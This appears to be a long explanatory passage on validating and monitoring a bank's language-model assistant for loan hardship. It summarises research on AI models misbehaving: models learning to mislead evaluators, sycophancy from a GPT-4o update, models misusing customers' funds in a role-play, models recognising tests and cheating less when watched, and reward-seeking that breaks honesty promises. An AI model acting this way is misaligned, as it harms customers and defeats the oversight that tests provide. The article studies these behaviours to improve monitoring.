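A validator can use the experts' second judgements to see whether the errors in the data are random or systematic. Suppose the experts reverse 60 of the 400 choices. If about 30 reversals favour the warmer reply and 30 the fuller one, the original mistakes look random, and a larger data set should help. If 55 of the 60 favour the fuller reply, the vendor needs different raters or clearer instructions.

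## What real outcomes can the output be checked against?

Better raters would give the vendor a better model, but the bank would still need outcomes analysis, which is meant to show whether its customers end up better off. For the car-loan scorecard, the bank waits and counts defaults, but the outcomes it can count for a language model depend on the job it gives the model.

### From defaults to thumbs-up buttons

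Bhattacharyya and colleagues separate bounded outputs, such as a category or an extracted passage, from newly written text. A bank needs carefully designed measures or expensive human reviewers to grade new text. We can further sort a bank's uses of AI models by the kind of outcome available to check the output against.

| Outcome available | Example of a use | What the validator compares | Main weakness |
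| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A later fact | Flagging card payments as likely fraud | Flags with the payments that investigators confirmed as fraud | The fact may come late, and other causes may affect it |
| A checkable answer | Reading the interest rate from a loan agreement | The model's figure with the figure in the agreement | A correct answer may leave out something important |
| An expert's opinion | Summarising a customer's complaint | The summary with a specialist's view of it | Specialists disagree and make mistakes |
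| The customer's satisfaction | Answering general questions in a chat | Replies with customers' ratings | Customers may not know whether a reply was right |

Outcomes analysis gets weaker down the table, though the top two rows are close. A checkable answer is available immediately and nobody disputes it, while a default can take two years to appear. But a record of defaults tests the model's predictions about the world, whereas matching a document shows only that the model read it correctly.

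When the output is checked against expert opinion, the expert's errors affect the score. Suppose an expert misgrades one reply in ten, whether the reply is right or wrong. An assistant that is right 98% of the time will score 88.4%, and one that is right 95% of the time will score 86%. In both cases, most of the apparent failures are grading mistakes, so the bank can't take the share of replies marked wrong as the true failure rate.

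Customer satisfaction can even rise as replies get worse. Suppose 80% of customers approve of a reply that mentions the interest on a deferral, and 90% approve of one that omits it. If the assistant omits the interest in 10% of replies, its approval rate is 81%. If it omits the interest in 60% of replies, its approval rate rises to 86%, and a validator who tracks only approval will report an improvement.

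The hardship assistant's work falls under all four headings. A program can check an interest figure, a lending specialist can judge whether the assistant suggested a suitable option, and the customer knows whether she felt well treated. The later fact that matters most is probably whether customers ask for help before they miss a payment. The bank can separate the assistant's effect from other causes, such as a new job, by randomly assigning half the customers to the assistant and half to a fixed menu of options that shows the interest. If 20% of the menu group miss a payment before applying, the bank needs about 6,000 customers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 18% in the assistant group. A large bank could find that many in a year. The trial would show whether the assistant helped, but not which of its replies made the difference.

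### When approval is both the target and the test

If a bank grades a preference-trained model by whether people similar to the vendor's raters approve of its answers, it repeats the measure the vendor trained the model on. This is much like testing a scorecard on the loans used to fit it. New raters guard against one person's quirks but not against a misconception many people share, such as the belief that interest stops during a deferral.

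*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured the gap between human approval and correctness in two tasks. In the first, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide whether the model was right. Careful readers with no time limit had already determined the correct answers. In the second task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a computer program, and a full set of tests determined whether each program worked.

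| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval after training | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions; public votes from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions; people's judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs; passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

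Correctness barely improved in any of the three. After training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its fabricated evidence was more convincing. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, it rose, and the model's answers misled evaluators far less often.

However, the experiment had a serious flaw. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports from an inspection of the code that the question task cut the passages short. In about 86% to 88% of examples, the model no longer had enough of the story to work out the answer. The reward models received none of the story. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to make its answers sound correct.

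Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version with full stories, a newer model and written reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%, the level expected from guessing. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near the level of guessing but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the newer model or the written reasoning probably also made some difference. They did not rerun the human study or retrain models for the other two versions.

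The 2024 results are now weak evidence that ordinary preference training makes models misleading. Chandna and colleagues still accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has happened in products trained on users' ratings. The results are better evidence that approval can rise without correctness improving when a model lacks the information it needs. The hardship assistant lacks that information whenever its search fails to find the bank's deferral policy.

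### Language models as graders

Specialists are slow and expensive, so banks may use an LLM judge instead. Payzun and colleagues think such judges are useful for grading open-ended replies, but that banks should not treat them as a source of truth. They cite research in which strong judges matched human preferences in some settings. That is mostly evidence that the judges agree with what people approve of, but a bank needs them to agree with people who know the right answer.

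Payzun and colleagues also list ways judges go wrong. Judges may favour the first answer they see, a longer answer, one with confident references (even invented ones) or one from their own family of models. They may also score friendly replies too highly, which is a particular problem here because the warmer reply is the one that omits the interest. Using several judges helps less than it seems to, because they may all make the same mistake.

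The validator can remedy some of these faults by showing each pair of answers in both orders, using judges from different companies and keeping the judge's version fixed. A criterion such as "states that interest keeps accruing" leaves less room for interpretation than "helpful". But the judge is still a model, so the bank has to validate its grades against those of specialists before relying on them.

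How often the judge agrees with the specialists can be a misleading measure. Suppose two lending specialists grade 400 replies and find that 20 omit the interest. The judge catches 12 of those 20 and wrongly flags 19 of the other 380, so it agrees with the specialists on 373 replies, or 93%. A judge that passed every reply would agree on 380, or 95%, despite catching none of the omissions.

The validator should instead report the share of bad replies the judge catches, here 60%, and the share of good replies it wrongly flags, here 5%. With those two rates, the validator can correct the judge's count:

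true failure rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

If the judge flags 8.3% of 10,000 new replies, the estimated failure rate is (8.3 − 5) / (60 − 5) = 6%. But the 60% catch rate comes from only 20 bad replies, and the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. The failure rate could therefore be from about 4% to 11%, even though the judge graded 10,000 replies. To narrow the range, specialists could delete the sentence about interest from 200 good replies and count how many the judge catches. Those omissions may be easier to spot than natural ones, so this test would probably overstate the catch rate a little.

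### Mortgage recommendations and later repayment

Lending is one of the few areas where researchers have compared a language model's output with later facts. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) first audited OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo using 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022. They made six versions of each application, one for every combination of race (Black or white) and credit score (640, 715 or 790), and asked the model whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate.

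GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. Being listed as Black reduced approval recommendations about as much as a 120-point drop in a white applicant's credit score. The model also recommended interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher for Black applicants. All eight models in the study, from three companies, recommended higher rates for Black applicants. When Bowen and colleagues signalled race only through names, GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap shrank to 1.3 percentage points and its interest-rate gap to 0.10 points.

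The researchers had also asked GPT-4 Turbo whether it would discriminate in evaluating loan applications, and it replied that it relied on objective criteria. A rater would probably have approved of that answer, but the paired applications showed it was wrong. Adding an instruction to "use no bias" to the original prompt removed the approval gap and cut the interest-rate gap by about 60%, so an audit like this can also help a bank find and test a remedy.

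To compare the model's recommendations with later outcomes, Bowen and colleagues used a separate sample of 1,000 mortgages that lenders had made in 2022. They followed each loan until late 2024 and found that 9.7% of borrowers fell at least 30 days behind. This time the model saw real credit scores and no information about race. A one-standard-deviation increase in its recommended rate was associated with an increase in delinquency of 5.9 percentage points, compared with 2.7 points for a one-standard-deviation increase in the rate lenders had charged relative to the market.

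This is the kind of outcomes analysis supervisors had in mind, and the model did well. But once Bowen and colleagues controlled for the borrower's credit score, the model's rate added no statistically significant information, so a bank that already had the score would have gained little from using the model.

When Bowen and colleagues disclosed borrowers' real race, the model recommended rates 0.43 percentage points higher for Black borrowers than for white borrowers with similar credit scores, debt ratios and loan-to-value ratios. They consider this unlikely to maximise profit, since the two groups fell behind at similar rates. That conclusion is less secure than the audit, because the delinquency estimate is imprecise. According to Bowen, Price and colleagues' (2026) slides of the same title, Black borrowers' delinquency rate was 2.5 points lower after the same adjustments, with a standard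 error of 4.3 points, so a real difference of several points in either direction would fit the data. The sample also leaves out applicants whom lenders rejected, a limitation it shares with ordinary scorecards. US lenders may not use race in the decision at all, so the legal problem remains whether or not the higher rates are profitable.

A newer audit, Tripathy and Buckmann's *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), found no such gap. It used 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name suggested a Black or a white person. The main model, Google's Gemma 3, treated the two groups alike in its approvals and in how strongly it favoured approval over denial. Tripathy and Buckmann work at the Bank of England but wrote in their own names.

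This may be progress, but the two studies tested different models, and the fair comparison is with the earlier results for names. A gap of 1.3 points would be only about 20 decisions in 1,500.

Tripathy and Buckmann also examined Gemma's internal calculations. As the model processed an application, its internal numbers for the two groups moved further apart at almost every layer, even though the final decisions matched. They multiplied the average difference between the groups' numbers and added it back partway through the calculation. At sensitive layers, this reversed nearly all decisions in one direction but had little effect in the other. In Qwen2.5, a Chinese model, the asymmetry was in the opposite direction.

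No applicant could make that change, and the researchers' adjustments were at least five times the average difference between the groups. In an experiment more relevant to a bank, they had a second language model rewrite the prompt repeatedly. It found wordings that made Gemma significantly biased against applicants with Black-associated names, none of which explicitly asked for biased decisions. A clean audit is therefore evidence about the prompt the bank tested, and a bank that rewrites its prompt needs to repeat the audit. Since the applicants were invented, the study has no repayment records to compare with the decisions.

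### Risk appetite and customers' money

Training a model to give more ethical answers can also change its financial judgement. *AI as Decision-Maker* (2024) tested a range of language models on economic tasks involving risk, before and after alignment training, which is meant to bring a model's answers into line with ethical standards. The training changed how much risk the models took. PromptLayer's *How Ethical Should AI Be*, a software company's summary of the research, adds an example in which models forecast companies' investment from earnings call transcripts. Aligned models gave more conservative forecasts, and some were so cautious that they missed signs of coming investment.

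A bank can check such forecasts because companies later report what they invested. If the forecasts average 4% growth and investment actually grows by 6%, the validator has a gap of two percentage points to explain or correct. The same caution would be much harder to detect in an assistant that gives savings advice, because customers may like cautious advice and the cost of missing out on growth may not be clear for decades.

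Other tests check the output against a rule instead of a later fact. *Chat Bankman-Fried* (2024) bases a role-play on the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Biancotti, Camassa and colleagues, economists and researchers at the Bank of Italy, wrote it in a personal capacity. The model plays the chief executive of a firm that holds customers' money and may use it only to fill their orders. The head of trading asks to borrow some of the money to save the firm. The model can refuse, lend half or lend the full amount, and either loan counts as misuse.

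The researchers ran the basic version 500 times on each of twelve models. The rate at which models misused customers' money ranged from 10% for OpenAI's o1-preview to 100% for its GPT-4o. The researchers then varied seven features of the scenario, including regulation, expected profit and the chief executive's attitude to risk, in about 54,000 further runs per model. Most changes had the expected effect, but only o1-preview responded as expected to the mention of possible internal audits, and o3-mini misused customers' money more often under strong governance.

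A bank could not have predicted these results from general benchmarks, because neither a standard knowledge test nor a sycophancy test correlated significantly with misuse. The exact rates matter less now, since even the newest model in the study, o3-mini, dates from January 2025. The scenario also told the model to maximise revenue and gave it only three choices, so the results are weak evidence of how a hardship assistant would behave. A bank can still use the method by writing its own scenario in which its policy clearly forbids an action and counting how often the assistant takes it.

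*FinSafetyBench* (2026) tests safety and compliance with harmful financial requests in two languages. Three master's students annotated its data. They may be able to label clear cases, such as a request to help launder money, but a bank would want compliance specialists to label borderline ones.

### What 3,000 clean trials establish

Suppose the bank uses the best yardstick it can find and the assistant passes every test. How much this establishes depends on the number of tests. If the assistant fails with probability *p* in each conversation, independently, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* conversations is

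(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. For 3,000 conversations, it is 1 − 0.05^(1/3000), or just under 0.1%. A bank with 3,000 clean trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%, but the assistant could still fail up to about 1,000 times in a million conversations.

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million conversations |
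| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

The true rate may be much lower than the limit, or zero. Whether the limit is low enough depends on the type of failure. A thousand customers relying on a fee waiver that doesn't exist would matter far more than a thousand clumsy greetings. One failure in 3,000 trials raises the limit to about 0.16%, and the bank would then need about 4,700 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 0.1%.

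The kind of outcome available affects how many trials the bank can run. A program can compare 300,000 interest figures with the correct ones overnight. A specialist who takes three minutes per reply needs 150 hours for 3,000 replies and 15,000 hours for 300,000. An LLM judge costs less than a specialist but misses some failures. If it catches only 60% of them and flags none of 3,000 replies, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.17%, rather than the 0.1% it would be if the judge caught every failure.

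The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real conversations. Suppose the bank writes 100 test questions and asks each one 30 times. If the assistant's failures depend mainly on the question, these 3,000 trials amount to only about 100 independent ones, and the upper limit is about 3%. Garcia-Lorite and Merino warn that rare events may not appear in a finite sample. Repeating the same 100 questions would do little to reveal them, so the bank would learn more by asking 3,000 different questions once each.

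## Do test results still hold when the model is in use?

Suppose the bank asks its hardship assistant 3,000 different questions and finds no failures. That result applies to a customer who writes six months later only if the same model answers her and behaves as it did in the tests. The bank could be nearly sure of both with the car-loan scorecard, because it holds the formula, and a debt ratio of 45% gives the same default probability in a test as in a real application.

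A bank can be less certain that test results still hold for a licensed language model, because the vendor may have replaced the model since the tests. The model may also have detected signs that it was being tested and answered differently, perhaps because its training rewarded any answer that satisfied a grader. Ongoing monitoring should reveal such differences, but only if the bank measures the behavior that differs.

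### OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, in about a year without changing its name. One of them, in April 2025, made the model markedly more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

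The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose the main signal scores a reply that corrects the user 0.5 higher than one that agrees, while the thumbs signal scores the agreeing reply 1 higher. If the thumbs signal gets 10% of the weight, the correcting reply wins by 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.35. If it gets 40%, the agreeing reply wins by 0.1, although neither signal has changed.

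OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before releasing it:

| Check | What it measured | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline tests | Performance on fixed test sets, such as mathematics, coding and chat | Generally good |
| Trial with a small share of users | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like the update |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Whether the model's behaviour felt right | Some testers said it felt slightly off |
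| Sycophancy test | Nothing, because the launch process didn't include one | None |

The testers' unease was mainly about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users in the trial had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

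A bank that based its alarms on customer satisfaction would probably have missed this fault. Approval can rise as replies get worse, as with the omitted interest, so an alarm triggered only by falling approval would not go off. The bank should investigate unexpected rises as well as falls, and set limits on particular behaviours, such as how often the assistant confirms a customer's false belief about interest.

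The bank also needs a rule for acting on concerns that nobody can yet quantify. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches on qualitative evidence even when user trials look good. The bank could similarly let any two of its lending specialists hold back an update until someone has investigated their concern.

### Three versions in five months

OpenAI didn't announce the April update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle. With a new version number, the bank at least knows that something has changed, but new versions can be released only months apart. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, the date of Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The gaps were 84 and 69 days, both too short for a three-month validation.

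A newer version is also not necessarily better in every respect. Anthropic reported mixed safety results for Fable 5.1 compared with its predecessor. The version number may not identify the model a customer is talking to, since Anthropic has Opus 4.8 answer some requests made to Fable 5. The bank's records should therefore show which model wrote each reply, if the vendor provides that information.

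### When a model recognises a test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests new models before their release. In one alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated. 凤凰网 reports this result in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news article on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's post, that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to oversee are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

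The 96% doesn't mean that the model behaved differently in 96% of runs, or even that it decided it was in a test. It also doesn't show how often the model would raise the same possibility with a real customer. Both matter to a bank, because

live failure rate − test failure rate = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) × (*f*₂ − *f*₁)

Here *s*₁ is the share of test conversations that the model treats as tests, and *s*₂ is the share of live ones. Its failure rate is *f*₁ when it treats a conversation as a test and *f*₂ when it doesn't. Suppose the assistant treats 96% of tests and 20% of live conversations as tests, and omits the interest in 1% of the conversations it treats as tests and 10% of the rest. The bank will measure a failure rate of 1.4%, while the rate for customers will be 8.2%. The difference would be zero if the assistant treated the same share of live conversations as tests, or if treating a conversation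 as a test had no effect on its replies.

There is some evidence on the second factor. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses a measure based on the model's internal activity. In 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5.2, that activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

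Another forum post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), reports a more direct experiment. The task was designed to tempt the model to cheat. Adding one line that called the task a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line cut Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. This was one artificial task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. But if the result holds, a bank that had found in September that mentioning a test made little difference would have had to check again in November.

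Ordinary bank tests are probably less recognizable as tests than AISI's were. In an earlier Claude model, thoughts of being in a test appeared in about 29% of transcripts, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. They were most common in dramatic scenarios, such as ones where the model could resist a shutdown. A bank test might instead use a message about a missed car payment, which looks much more like everyday use.

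However, a bank also runs tests that look less ordinary. For example, a validator may invent a customer who asks for help hiding income, to see whether the assistant would give it. Real customers rarely make such requests, so the bank relies heavily on tests for them, but these are also the tests a model is most likely to recognise as tests.

The bank can make its tests less recognisable by using real customers' messages with the personal details changed. It can also copy peralice's method and add a line about testing to half of its test conversations. If the assistant omits the interest in 2% of the conversations with the line and 8% of those without it, suspicion of being tested probably affects the ordinary test results too. Equal rates would be weaker evidence that suspicion has no effect, because the assistant may have suspected a test in both halves.

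### Models trained to please a grader

A model might behave differently in tests than in use because its training taught it to look for what earns a high score. When doing what its developer wants also earns the highest score, a model that tries to score well will behave the same as one that tries to do what its developer wants, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They work at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Their method has three steps:

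1. Write two sets of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The other set swaps these preferences.
2. Train one copy of the model on each set, so that the two copies acquire opposite beliefs.
3. Give both copies the same task and compare how often they do what the grader supposedly wants.

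The documents describe what the grader and the leadership prefer but never how AI models behave, so the copies have no behaviour to imitate. The documents include the leadership's opposite preference because a well-meaning model told only about the grader might assume that everyone else wanted the same thing. Højmark and colleagues avoided stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might recognise that as a test.

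The researchers first tried the method on three models they had deliberately trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified which group each model had been trained to please. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run focused on capabilities, without safety training. The model could complete one task only by breaking a promise to be honest with its supervisor.

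| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before it was given any documents, the late version had broken the promise at close to the 87% rate. It became mostly honest when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, so its honesty seems to have depended on what it expected to score well. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions also followed the coding style the grader supposedly favored more than earlier versions did. When the documents instead described a conflict between users and leadership, the results changed comparatively little during training.

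In a separate experiment with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, training the model to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

These results are strong evidence that reinforcement learning can produce this behaviour, but weak evidence of how common it is in a bank's assistant. The o3 versions had no safety training, and the tasks were about programming. An automated check graded the code, whereas a reward model in preference training predicts raters' choices. Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the tasks they tested. They suggest, but did not test, that a chat model trained on human feedback may be most aware of what is rewarded in conversations.

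The hardship bank's assistant might mention interest only when there are signs that someone will check. It would then pass every test that contained those signs. The bank can't run the document experiment without retraining the vendor's model, but it can keep its marking criteria out of anything the assistant reads and include test conversations that give no hint that interest is being tested.

### What monitoring can catch

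The simplest protection against overnight changes is a contract that fixes the model version. The bank should also record its own instructions, policy documents and settings, since a change to any of them can alter the replies. A fixed version keeps its known faults, and the vendor will eventually retire it. Before switching to a new version, the bank can send it copies of customers' messages for a few weeks without showing anyone its replies.

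Repeating the same tests can reveal unannounced changes. Garcia-Lorite and Merino propose keeping the distribution of answers from the original tests as a baseline for later comparisons. The method needs only the model's replies, so it works even if the vendor keeps everything else secret. Suppose the bank runs the same 400 conversations every week, and omissions rise from 8 to 20. A difference that large would occur by chance only about one time in 50, and customers can't have caused it because the questions are the same.

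The bank also needs to read live conversations. It has about 400 hardship customers a week, and a specialist could review a random sample of 100 of their conversations in five hours, at three minutes each. Suppose the assistant normally omits the interest 2% of the time, and the bank investigates whenever the sample contains six or more omissions. The bank would then have less than one false alarm a year on average. If the omission rate rose to 10%, the bank would have a 94% chance of catching the increase in the first week.

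Comparing the two sources helps to locate the cause:

| Repeated test set | Live sample | Where to look first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worse | Worse | A change in the model, instructions or documents |
| Unchanged | Worse | New kinds of question from customers, or different behaviour in tests |
| Worse | Unchanged | A fault in situations that customers rarely raise |

When only the live sample gets worse, the bank can replay customers' opening messages in its test system, using the same model version and documents. If the assistant omits the interest in 8% of the live replies but only 2% of the replayed ones, the difference must come from something about the test setting rather than the messages, though it may be as simple as a missing account record. The replay works best for opening messages, because later messages depend on the assistant's earlier replies.

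Sampling often misses rare failures. If the assistant invents a fee waiver in one conversation in 1,000, a weekly sample of 100 will include a case about once every ten weeks. A program that searches every reply for mentions of waivers would find such cases much sooner.

Complaints can reveal faults that nobody thought to look for, but they are slow and incomplete. If 40 customers a week don't hear about the interest and one in 50 of them complains, the bank will receive less than one complaint a week on average. Those complaints may come only after customers see the extra interest on a statement.

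The bank should decide in advance which events require new validation work. Morrison Foerster report that the OCC's November framework suggests reassessing a use of AI when it changes materially, and setting monitoring thresholds according to the possible consequences, expected variability and rate of change. For the hardship assistant, the triggers might be:

- **A new model version:** the full set of tests, including the comparison with and without a line about testing.
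- **New instructions, documents or settings:** the 400 repeated conversations, plus new ones about whatever changed.
- **Six or more omissions in a weekly sample:** a replay of the live messages, with employees answering customers until the bank knows the cause.
- **A complaint about an untested fault:** a search for similar replies and an addition to the test set.

The bank shouldn't leave it to the vendor to decide which changes are material. OpenAI thought the GPT-4o update was too subtle to announce.

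### Where the likeness to ordinary drift ends

Bankers can reply that none of this is very new, because credit scorecards also get worse after validation and banks already track that drift. Brokers even learn how to raise an applicant's score, much as a model can learn to please its grader.

This reply is right about much of the practical work. A team that monitors scorecards already knows how to draw a sample, set a threshold and investigate a breach, so the bank would be foolish to build a separate process from scratch.

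But a scorecard's formula stays the same while its customers change, usually over months. A vendor can change a language model itself for every customer within two days, as OpenAI did. A quarterly review that suits the scorecard could miss the whole episode.

The comparison with a scorecard is weakest for a model that recognises tests. Brokers may manipulate a scorecard's inputs, but the scorecard applies the same calculation whether or not it is being validated. More test data therefore gives the bank a better estimate of how the scorecard will treat similar applicants. If the hardship assistant answers differently when it detects signs of a test, another 3,000 recognisable tests would only make the bank more certain of how the assistant behaves in tests.

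## Can a bank see enough of a vendor's model?

When more tests can't establish how an assistant behaves with customers, the bank has a stronger reason to ask how the vendor trained it. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and OCC say it is sound practice for a bank to understand a model it buys, and they allow an outside party to validate it. They don't say how much a bank must understand when the vendor withholds nearly everything, as vendors usually do with preference training.

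### What developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they make public. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024. The fall is hard to interpret because 55 of the questions were new and others had become stricter.

The scores by topic are more useful to a validator. On average, companies earned 67% of the points for describing how their models should behave, but only 31% for describing how they acquired their training data. The index's item-by-item reports, published by Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), include the *Anthropic Transparency Report*, which covers Claude 4, and the *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which covers o3. A bank might well license models from either company.

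| Design choice | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who the raters were | Workers on data platforms help with "preference selection"; further details are proprietary | Mentions "human trainers" without details |
| Instructions to raters | Older research papers describe some, but it is unclear whether they still apply | Not disclosed |
| How the company filtered its training data | Names two methods among several | Mentions "rigorous filtering" without details |
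| Written rules for behaviour | Full marks | Three-quarters of the marks |
| Results of risk tests | Published, but without the code and prompts needed to repeat them | Published, with the same gap |

None of the 100 questions is specifically about a reward model or the penalty strength β, so a company could score 100 without revealing how accurately its reward model predicts raters' choices. The closest questions cover the stages of training and the goal of each. Anthropic earned three of the 34 points for how it built its model, all for data acquisition, so it earned none for these questions.

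A high score also doesn't mean that the training suited a bank. A developer can get credit on raters' pay, location and working conditions by stating that it doesn't know. IBM scored 95, with full marks on how it built its model, which shows that a vendor can disclose much more than most do. A validator would still have to read IBM's answers to find out whether its raters knew anything about loans.

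Banks may have some influence over what vendors disclose. The three companies with the highest scores, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more information because they take on some of a model's risks. But one company declined to take part because it considered this kind of transparency inappropriate for firms that sell to businesses. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also shows that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before.

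Anthropic's newer *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data for images as well as text, but doesn't give the number of comparisons or describe the raters. It mentions that chats may enter training when users send feedback through thumbs buttons. Thumbs ratings contributed to GPT-4o's flattery, so even this brief mention gives a validator a reason to test for flattery.

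Bhattacharyya and colleagues recognise that vendors usually share few development details, and respond with a literature review. A review is worth doing, but it can't reveal unpublished rater instructions.

### What European law adds

Anthropic's summary follows a format set by the EU, whose AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare three accounts of each model.

| Account | Who can get it | What it covers |
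| --- | --- | --- |
| Public summary | Anyone | The main sources of training content |
| Documentation for builders | Firms that build the model into their own AI systems | Capabilities and limitations, intended tasks, technical requirements, the type and origin of training data, and how the developer curated them |
| Technical file | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Key design choices with their rationale and assumptions, what the model is designed to optimise, and how the developer obtained and selected data |

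Preference data are training data, so the documentation for builders should cover them. But the Act doesn't name them, and a developer might satisfy the duty to describe their type and origin with a sentence such as "paid contractors compared pairs of answers". The developer can also protect its trade secrets.

The technical file is much closer to what a validator needs. Its contents resemble the conceptual soundness part of SR 26-2, which covers design choices, assumptions and data selection, but a bank has no right to see the file. If the hardship bank serves only American customers, it probably has no right to the documentation for builders either, though a vendor that has written that documentation for European firms could share it at almost no extra cost.

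Wan and colleagues note that these duties took effect in August 2025 and that penalties for breaking them began a year later. The Act exempts many open-source models from the second and third accounts unless they pose "systemic risk". A bank that chooses an open model for its transparency could therefore have a weaker claim to documents about it.

California's AB 2013 also requires developers to describe their training data publicly, including the sources and owners of data sets and the number and types of data points. Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, complains that Anthropic's disclosure appears to be entirely AI-generated, and doubts that developers take the law seriously. An AI-generated disclosure can still be accurate, but a validator would want to know which employee had checked it.

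### Models the bank can download

The bank could use an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. It could then run the model on its own computers, keep the same version for years and examine the internal calculations. It would give up little in ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that open models are about four months behind closed ones on average, and that either kind can do tasks that take less than eight hours, while explaining a loan deferral takes a few minutes.

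However, vendors can release a model's weights without fully disclosing how it was trained. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. DeepSeek and Alibaba both release their weights but scored only 32 and 26 on the transparency index.

If a developer publishes both the starting model and the finished one, the bank can at least measure how much training changed a reply. Suppose the starting model leaves out the interest on a deferral in 40% of replies, and the finished model does so in 83%. The odds have risen by a factor of

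(83/17) / (40/60) = 7.3

After ideal preference training, this factor equals exp(score difference / β), so the score difference is about 2 × β. The validator knows that training encouraged the omission, but can't tell whether 73% of raters preferred the shorter reply and β was 0.5, or 88% preferred it and β was 1. With the preference data, the validator could estimate the share of raters who preferred the shorter reply and calculate β from it.

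Some public and non-profit projects publish their data. Mozilla describes a Swiss consortium that released a national model with its weights, data and training code. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, published the preference data for its Olmo 3 models in 2025. For the reasoning version, it marked answers from a large language model as preferred and answers from a much smaller one as rejected, so a validator would have no human raters to interview about those pairs. If both models tended to omit the interest, such pairs would also do little to correct that.

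### Training on the bank's own preferences

The bank could also train the model further on its own lending staff's choices. This need not be very expensive. Tavasoli, Sharbaf and Madani (2025), in *Responsible Innovation*, describe methods such as low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small number of added ones.

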